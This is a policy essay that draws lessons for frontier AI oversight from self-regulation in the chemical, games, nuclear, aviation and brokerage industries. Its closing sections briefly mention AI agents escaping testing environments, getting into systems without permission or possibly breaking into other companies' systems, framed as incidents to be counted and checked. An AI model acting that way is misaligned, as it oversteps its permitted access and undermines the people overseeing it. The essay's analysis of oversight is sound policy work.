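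King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, based on the smallest accidental spill that requires an emergency response. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

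Companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. This second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that they found no sign that membership reduced pollution.

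The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only that figure could have made its programme look very successful. Lenox credited the decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members.

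Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

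They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase would undo three to four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the work by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no average reduction among members and, in some versions of the analysis, an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution. The method also assumes that what a company such as Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help it cut pollution in Louisiana, which may not be true.

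### Accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had a higher rate, with 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members.

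To separate the effect of Responsible Care from differences between companies that join and those that don't, the study used rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that already had to install equipment to control these pollutants could join at little extra cost. The equipment cleans air before it leaves the plant, so it shouldn't do much to prevent falls or explosions. The study estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

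There are reasons to doubt this estimate. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. It also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the rate that non-members actually had. Members' plants may well have been more dangerous, but that is a large difference. When the economists compared members with similar non-members instead, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. At $26 million in property damage per accident, even that reduction would save the 1,037 member plants about $180 million a year.

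If both sets of findings are roughly right, companies probably gained more from improving safety than from cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that fewer accidents mean lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits, and that managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Workers also wanted to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution often required expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, so a company that spent the money might get nothing in return.

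Similarly, AI developers have kept their promises to publish information better than their promises to hold back a model. A voluntary code can probably help a developer take measures that are already in its interest, such as protecting its model weights from theft. Responsible Care gives little reason to expect a code to help with safeguards that are expensive and mainly benefit people outside the company.

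The chemical industry did respond to criticism. The Duke Chronicle reported that by 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. In 2005, Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for every participant.

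However, certification did not have a clear effect on accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares members and non-members before and after the change, using 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, and reports no statistically significant difference. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The comparison also leaves out pollution, where the programme had done worst. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an independent audit will fix a weak code.

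### Why poor performers join

Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the members its organisers least want. A company with a bad record gains more from a respectable badge than one with a good record does, so it has more reason to join if the association can't or won't turn it away.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and outsiders know that 30 of them are careless but not which ones. An association admits any company that signs its code. If 25 careless companies and 25 careful ones join, half of the members are careless, compared with five of the 50 companies outside. A customer who chose a company because it was a member would be more likely to get a careless one than a customer who avoided members.

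The lack of checks also creates moral hazard, where a company joins and then makes less effort because membership protects it from criticism. King and Lenox compare such a code to a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. After an accident, a member can show that it followed accepted practice.

Responsible Care seems to have given its members some protection from the effects of one another's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that accidents at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This helps careful companies, which suffer less for a rival's mistakes, but it also gives them less reason to police that rival. Members gained this protection without any clear improvement in their pollution.

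A dirty company might join for cover, but also because it has the most to learn from cleaner ones. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed in later or that clean ones left to avoid them. So far, AI commitments have mostly attracted the better performers first. The first companies to sign the White House pledges, for example, outscored those that signed later. But Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and still got one of the worst safety grades. If signing starts to help companies win contracts or keep regulators away, more of them will want to sign, whether or not they mean to keep their commitments.

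### Video games

The American games industry rates its own products, and an "M" marks a game that may be suitable only for people aged 17 and over. The rating did not stop shops from selling M-rated games to younger children. The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, a US consumer protection agency, tested this by sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy them. These are the shares who succeeded:

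| Survey | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bought an M-rated game** | 85% | 78% | 69% | 42% | 20% | 13% | 13% |

The ratings were already in place in 2000, when 85% of the children in the FTC's tests could buy the games, so the code alone wasn't working. The tests showed retailers how badly they were doing. The head of a retail trade body, the Entertainment Merchants Association, recalled that people in the industry were "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results. A shop could not easily cheat, because any teenage customer might be an FTC tester. Publishing the results also let parents and legislators compare one year with the next. In 2005 the FTC found that national chains sold to 35% of its shoppers and local or regional shops to 63%, perhaps because a chain has more reputation to lose.

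But measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC ran similar tests on other products with worse results. In 2013, 47% of the children could still buy music CDs with a warning label, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement* (2013). The figure had been 72% in 2009, after nine years of testing.

In 2008, retailers attributed the survey results to the industry's spending on enforcement, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. They may be right, but that doesn't explain why the industry spent the money. One likely reason is that many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban sales of violent games to minors, as Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported in 2006. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban of this kind on free speech grounds, which made the threat of legislation much weaker.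 Sales to children still did not rise in the next survey, perhaps because checking a teenager's age had by then become routine and cost shops little.

Something similar could work for part of AI safety. A government agency could put the same dangerous questions to every public model each quarter, without telling the developers which accounts it was using, and publish how many each model answered. Anthropic gave Congress figures of roughly this kind, but it did the testing itself. Refusals are only a small part of the problem, however, and no test as simple as using a secret shopper to check whether a shop sells a game to a child shows whether an AI agent might break into another company's systems.

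### The EU's disinformation code

In 2018, online platforms and advertisers agreed to an EU code of practice against disinformation. They strengthened it in 2022, and it now contains 43 commitments and 128 measures, according to the Transparency Centre's *The Code*. The code is especially relevant because its signatories Google, Meta and Microsoft also develop AI.

The code began as self-regulation, but the companies later asked the EU to give it legal recognition. The European Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February 2025. Since 1 July 2025, the code has been part of the system for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and signatories have had to undergo an independent annual audit.

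That law already required the largest platforms to deal with serious risks, including harm to elections and public debate (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). Following the whole code may now count as a suitable way to reduce these risks, according to EUbusiness. A platform can still stay out, and X was the only major one that did, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. But X has the same legal duty as the others. The disinformation code has therefore moved from a joint industry code to co-regulation in about seven years.

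While the code was voluntary, reviewers found the platforms' reporting inadequate. In 2020, ERGA, a group of European media regulators, reviewed the original code and complained that platforms were not releasing enough data for anyone to verify their reports. In a 2024 paper, Stephan Mündges and Kirsty Park examined the platforms' first reports under the stronger version and found that many fell short of what the companies had promised to disclose. The first reports since the code gained legal recognition cover the second half of 2025. Even these reports describe measures that signatories "say they are taking", according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*.

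Annual audits should make the reports more reliable, but they will not show whether Europeans see less disinformation, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Many people also object to the aim of reducing it. Senator Schmitt told the 2025 hearing that people should hear all points of view and make their own decisions (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). AI developers have a somewhat easier task here, since almost everyone agrees that AI should not help terrorists build weapons.

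At that hearing, Altman recommended an approach like the one America took to the internet, which he said had led the country to flourish. A senator then asked whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. "I would say not particularly," Altman replied, according to a machine transcript on Coconote. GeekWire's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT will probably not replace Google* also reported the concession.

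The remark complicates the argument that AI should follow the internet's example, because the children who were harmed shared little in the economic gains. It doesn't prove that stricter laws would have protected them better. Altman also warned Schmitt against treating AI like social media, since people mostly use AI one on one. The distinction is fair, but a child who confides in a chatbot is not obviously safer than one who posts in public. In May 2026, OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to impose legal duties on platforms, according to Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*. Cruz, who had praised the light rules of the 1990s, promised to help get the bill signed into law.

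### Regulating themselves to avoid a law

Companies often regulate themselves because they fear legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In the model, people who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby for it, so companies can prevent the law by doing just enough voluntarily that campaigning is no longer worth the effort.

For example, suppose a pollution law would benefit a town by $30 million, and campaigning for it would cost the townspeople $10 million. If the local factories do nothing, the townspeople will campaign and end up $20 million better off. But if the factories voluntarily make improvements worth $21 million to the town, a law would add only $9 million, less than the cost of the campaign. The townspeople end up $1 million better off than with the law, and the factories avoid stricter rules. In the 1998 version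 of their paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

If campaigning costs $25 million, however, the factories need to offer only a little over $5 million. If it costs more than $30 million, they need to offer nothing. In this model, the factories regulate themselves less as campaigning becomes more expensive, because the threat of a campaign is weaker.

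Maxwell and his colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to estimate how likely regulation was, and found that companies released less where membership was higher. This fits the model, but conservationists can also organise boycotts or complain to existing regulators, so fear of new laws may not explain the whole effect.

The argument applies to Cruz's proposed ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state AI laws. If companies knew that no state could act for ten years, and did not expect Congress to act either, they would lose one of their main reasons to develop the demanding standards that supporters of self-regulation might expect from them.

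### What went with less harm

According to King, the features that successful programmes share include outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to change the rules as problems appear. The cases in this section mostly fit. Sales of M-rated games to children fell under a simple rule, public testing by the government and a threat of legislation. Chemical accidents seem to have fallen because preventing them also saved companies money. Members of Responsible Care did no better on pollution when they set their own targets and faced no penalty, even though the government published their emissions. The effect of self-regulation on disinformation is largely unknown.

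This is weak evidence for any general rule. The games industry had several of these advantages at once, so we can't tell from its record which one mattered most. Comparisons within an industry are more useful. Pollution and accidents involved the same chemical companies under the same programme, and the same agency tested sales of games and CDs. But these are only two comparisons, and the chemical one depends on contested statistics.

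King and Lenox made a similar point about their own work, which covered thousands of plants but only one programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate about other voluntary pollution schemes, which some economists find quite effective and others find useless or worse.

All three industries were also subject to some laws, so none of them shows what companies would do without any legal constraints. Researchers could study chemical safety only because there had been 304 serious accidents to count. An AI programme meant to prevent a catastrophe could appear to work for years because the catastrophe was unlikely in any one year.

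## Industry oversight backed by a regulator: nuclear power and aircraft

Nuclear power and aircraft manufacturing both combine private checks with a government agency that can shut a plant or ground a plane. American nuclear companies inspect each other, and aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the government's certification work. Both industries have become much safer over the decades, but each arrangement has failed badly at least once.

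### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation but frightened the public, and the companies that ran other reactors realised that one careless operator could ruin them all. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 history of the institute, describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The companies also share financial risk, because federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance.

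Every company that runs an American power reactor belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room because they have worked in control rooms themselves. The teams spend about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they see with INPO's standards, which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum. They present their findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

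INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shows them to the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive who could ignore a critical letter may find it harder to ignore having his plant rated the worst in the country in front of his peers. The ratings also affect the cost of insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies own jointly. Secrecy probably makes staff more candid with inspectors, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from finding out how INPO rates it.

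The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs up INPO's oversight. It licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at the plants, and can fine a company or order it to shut down a reactor.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of what INPO could do without the NRC. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what happened there in a letter to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

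In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant was getting worse, and told the chief executive. They complained of a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to confront poor work. A year later they rated the plant 5. Senior managers were so defensive about this that INPO wrote a special letter to the chief executive. Pate also went to Philadelphia to see him after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. In October 1986, the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

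Late that year, the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management without result, then went to the NRC. The NRC learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut the one reactor still running because the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Witnesses told the company's investigators about video games and rubber band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

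INPO had therefore identified the plant's underlying problems more than two years before the shutdown and repeatedly warned the right people, but it could not make them act. Even after the shutdown, the company at first refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation.

But INPO became more influential after the NRC closed the plant, because the company needed the agency's permission to reopen it. Pate told a committee of the board that the recovery plan would not produce lasting change because it left corporate management much as it was. In a letter in January 1988, he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed headquarters for tolerating it. He asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticism became public, according to the campaign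 group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

The regulator did not do especially well either. In June 1986, the NRC had fined the company $200,000 for a series of operators' errors, but the plant carried on much as before. Neither the NRC's inspectors nor INPO's discovered the sleeping operators, and the sleeping might have continued for much longer without the six engineers. The shutdown was a far stronger penalty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, it lasted about two years and cost the company around $250 million, which is about 1,250 times the fine.

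Pate's letter also gives INPO's own account of events. In his covering letter, Austin wrote that the company had "aggressively addressed" its problems since 1984, but accepted that it had failed to correct their causes.

### How much credit INPO deserves

A reactor shuts down automatically when its safety systems detect a problem, so a plant with fewer of these shutdowns usually has fewer equipment faults and operator errors. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that the typical American plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010.

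INPO probably helped, but it is hard to know how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s, and new plants tend to have more faults. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Since every American operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemical companies.

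Counting shutdowns also misses some dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The reactor kept running while the hole grew, and neither INPO nor the NRC noticed it.

The oil spill commission was nevertheless impressed enough to recommend a similar institute for offshore drilling. It wanted the institute to supplement a stronger government regulator rather than replace one.

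### How aircraft manufacturers certify their own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliner designs, doesn't have enough engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees belong to a special unit and are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays them.

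The case for delegation is much like the case for letting AI developers test their own models. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else. Delegating routine checks should also leave the FAA more time for the dangerous parts, but this works only if the FAA knows which parts those are.

### The 737 MAX

In 2011, Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put bigger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines had to go further forward and higher, which could make the nose pitch up too far in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

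In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA, because no specific rule required it to, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the problem within four seconds. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that this assumption led to a less critical safety rating for MCAS, which allowed Boeing to avoid a more complex assessment.

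In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising the novelty of MCAS might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. FAA engineers did not give MCAS special attention, partly because it looked like a minor change to a familiar system.

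On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a much stronger version of MCAS, which could now activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The House investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

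The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing has cited this in its defence, correctly pointing out that it told regulators about MCAS many times and sometimes called it new. But telling one office about a new danger does little good if a different office has to assess it.

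By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept approval of two safety assessments covering MCAS, but it handed both to Boeing over the next two months. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* explains that an FAA engineer who recommended delegating approval did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. The engineer might have objected if they had known, and delegation removed the FAA's last good opportunity to find out. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

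On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA issued an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS, and it did not begin its own detailed analysis of the system until January 2019. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people.

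By then the FAA had also failed to act on a known risk. In December 2018, its analysts had estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the plane three days after the second crash, later than any other country's regulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

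Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Transportation Department's independent inspector general reached similar conclusions. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process dealt poorly with new technology in an old design and did not make Boeing's delegated employees independent enough. This is more worrying than if somebody had broken the rules, because everyone could have followed them and still certified a dangerous plane.

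### What happened to Boeing's powers

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Aviacionaldia (2025) describes as a sweeping reform of certification. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move critical controls without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. The FAA also can't delegate work on a new critical feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions match the failures of the MAX quite closely, so they may do less to prevent other kinds of failure.

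Passing a law did not end the pressure on the people doing the work. Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Whistleblowers later told the committee that FAA offices were still understaffed and that engineers at several manufacturers still faced undue pressure.

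The FAA has since made several changes to Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which each finished plane needs in addition to the approval of its design. Boeing used to issue these itself, but the FAA took over for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA's head admitted that the agency's oversight had been too lenient, and the agency limited production to 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026).

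From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some planes in alternating weeks, which let the agency compare Boeing's checks with its own at the same factories (FAA, 2025). Over eight months it saw similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026). The comparison has limits, since Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and a final check on each plane can't reveal a fault in the design they all share, such as MCAS.

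### Aviation's long-run record

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a poor basis for judging a system that certifies aircraft for billions of passengers. In a 2024 paper, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Flying became about 39 times safer, even though the later period includes both crashes.

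American regulators delegated work to manufacturers throughout those decades, so delegation is evidently compatible with extraordinary safety, but it may not have contributed much to it. Engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and new instruments warned them about mountains and other planes. Independent investigators also published the causes of crashes, so the whole industry could learn from each one.

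At the 2025 Senate hearing, Altman said that air passengers don't want to do their own safety testing. They don't have to because other people test the plane, the government must approve its design, and investigators find out what went wrong if it crashes. Passengers also benefit from a record of many millions of flights. Boeing's assurances alone would not have earned the same trust, and they were far from enough to return the 737 MAX to service after its crashes.

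Aviation's best model for AI is therefore an agency that delegates routine tests to companies but understands the new and dangerous features well enough to check them itself. The agency would also need to take the work back when a company does it badly.

### When companies police themselves

Peach Bottom and the MAX are single cases, both famous because something went wrong. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides broader evidence from American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and reporting their own violations, under a government policy that offers lower penalties in return. Short and Toffel examined whether these facilities then complied better or had only made a symbolic commitment.

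Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through, as the Peach Bottom case might suggest. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

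The result about threats complicates the idea that governments should frighten companies into regulating themselves. A company that commits to regulating itself to avoid punishment may do just enough to look cooperative. Regular inspection seems to work better, perhaps because it reassures a careful company that its rivals aren't cheating. But the facilities chose whether to make the commitment, so differences between them might explain some of the results.

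### How well frontier AI fits

AI developers have some reason to fear one another's accidents. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face helped prompt calls to slow down the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island threatened every reactor owner. But no law makes Google help pay for an accident at OpenAI. American electricity companies also had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share their best methods without losing customers to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one might gain from a rival's disgrace.

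Frontier AI mostly lacks agreed measures of safety. Reactor operators could count automatic shutdowns, which were frequent enough in the 1980s to show whether a plant was improving. AI developers could count the times an agent escapes its testing environment or gets into a system without permission. They would first have to agree on which incidents to count, and someone else would have to check the figures, since a developer that looks harder for escapes will find more of them. Even a good count could miss a serious hidden problem like the hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse.

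The AI industry also lacks a strong regulator behind it, at least in the United States, where government testing is still voluntary. The EU has stronger powers but few staff to use them. When the American government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, it did not provide clear grounds or a process for lifting the suspension, as there had been for Peach Bottom. Evaluators inside an AI company could find problems as early as INPO's inspectors did and still have management ignore their findings for just as long.

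## A supervised industry regulator: the record in finance and the proposals for AI

The law requires American stockbrokers to join a private regulator, which they fund and a government agency oversees. This regulator is the usual example of a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO). An SRO can punish its members itself, whereas the nuclear industry's institute can embarrass a badly run plant but only a separate regulator can shut it. In 2026, Google, the head of its AI laboratory and reportedly the US Treasury all suggested an SRO for frontier AI.

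### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. A brokerage firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can only leave the business, whereas a company that dislikes the New York Stock Exchange's rules can list its shares on Nasdaq instead.

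FINRA writes rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and how firms supervise their staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, has final authority over them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC can reverse it within 60 days. A larger change must first go through public comment and SEC approval, a process that often takes a few months.

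Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a firm has charged customers for trades they never ordered. FINRA can order the firm to repay the customers, or it can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and expulsion ends the firm's business as a broker. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

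### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. By April 2026, every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas. Its three "core mandates" are to identify good practices and support standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments and academics share information. It has no legal power to inspect or fine members, and they can leave at any time.

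The Forum also chooses its members in almost the opposite way to FINRA. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founding announcement, opened membership to developers that show a "strong commitment" to safety. That suits a group that shares research, but a regulator most needs power over the companies without that commitment. Brokers can't legally trade without joining FINRA, so its members include some of the worst brokers in America.

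### Finance's record

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), failed badly in the 1990s despite compulsory membership. Dealers then quoted Nasdaq share prices in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. The gap between their buying and selling prices therefore rarely fell below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 instead of $125.

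Newspapers reported the finding in May of that year. Within two trading days, dealers in Microsoft, Intel and several other big shares started using odd eighths, and the gap on those shares fell by almost half.

The NASD was supposed to police these dealers. In 1996, the SEC found that the NASD had known about the pricing convention but failed to investigate it properly, and that the big dealers had too much influence over the organization. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. Two academics with price data had done more to expose the convention in one paper than the NASD had in years. Outsiders would find it harder to expose problems in AI, because developers don't publish their test results the way a stock market publishes prices.

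A larger study by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) tracked individual American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. As a result, only about 28 of every 100 offenders were out of the industry a year later.

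The study doesn't compare FINRA with a government regulator, so it doesn't show whether a government regulator would have removed more offenders. Egan and his co-authors could do the study only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records.

Kahn (2026) collects other complaints in *A FINRA for AI?* Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. That is hard to defend, even if SLCG may have a low threshold for finding fault because it advises law firms that bring securities cases.

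FINRA's defenders can point out that government regulators fail too. The SEC missed Bernie Madoff's fraud for years despite repeated warnings. Thomas adds that SROs have learned from their scandals. After the odd-eighths affair, the SEC required more diverse boards with seats for the public, and after Madoff, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC has compared SROs with other designs and consistently concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture.

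That conclusion may be right for brokers, whose offences are common, leave records, and usually cause limited financial losses. It is less reassuring for a danger whose first occurrence could be catastrophic.

### Money and expertise

The best argument for copying FINRA is probably that an industry body could hire people who understand frontier models. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. The government's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million, which would pay for 15 such engineers and leave nothing for computers. An industry body with 200 of them would need $200 million a year. A dozen members splitting that equally would each pay about $17 million, or 0.03% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion.

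Congress could instead fund a government regulator through industry fees and exempt it from the usual pay limits. Thomas concedes this, but says Congress has never given a direct regulator all these advantages, though it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

Thomas thinks a self-regulatory body would find it easier to watch a dozen AI developers than thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster can hide. But each developer would also be far more powerful than a typical brokerage. A brokerage's threat to leave FINRA would matter little, while an AI regulator that lost Google's cooperation would be in serious trouble. Thomas recognises this and asks for strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor that is willing to intervene.

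### Constitutional limits

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private regulator. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help run a regulatory programme only if public officials keep the final authority.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a brokerage challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through a fast-track process. In 2024, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary and did not strike down FINRA as a whole. But an AI industry regulator that blocked a frontier model could cost the developer billions of dollars, so a court might well want the government to review the merits of that decision before it took effect.

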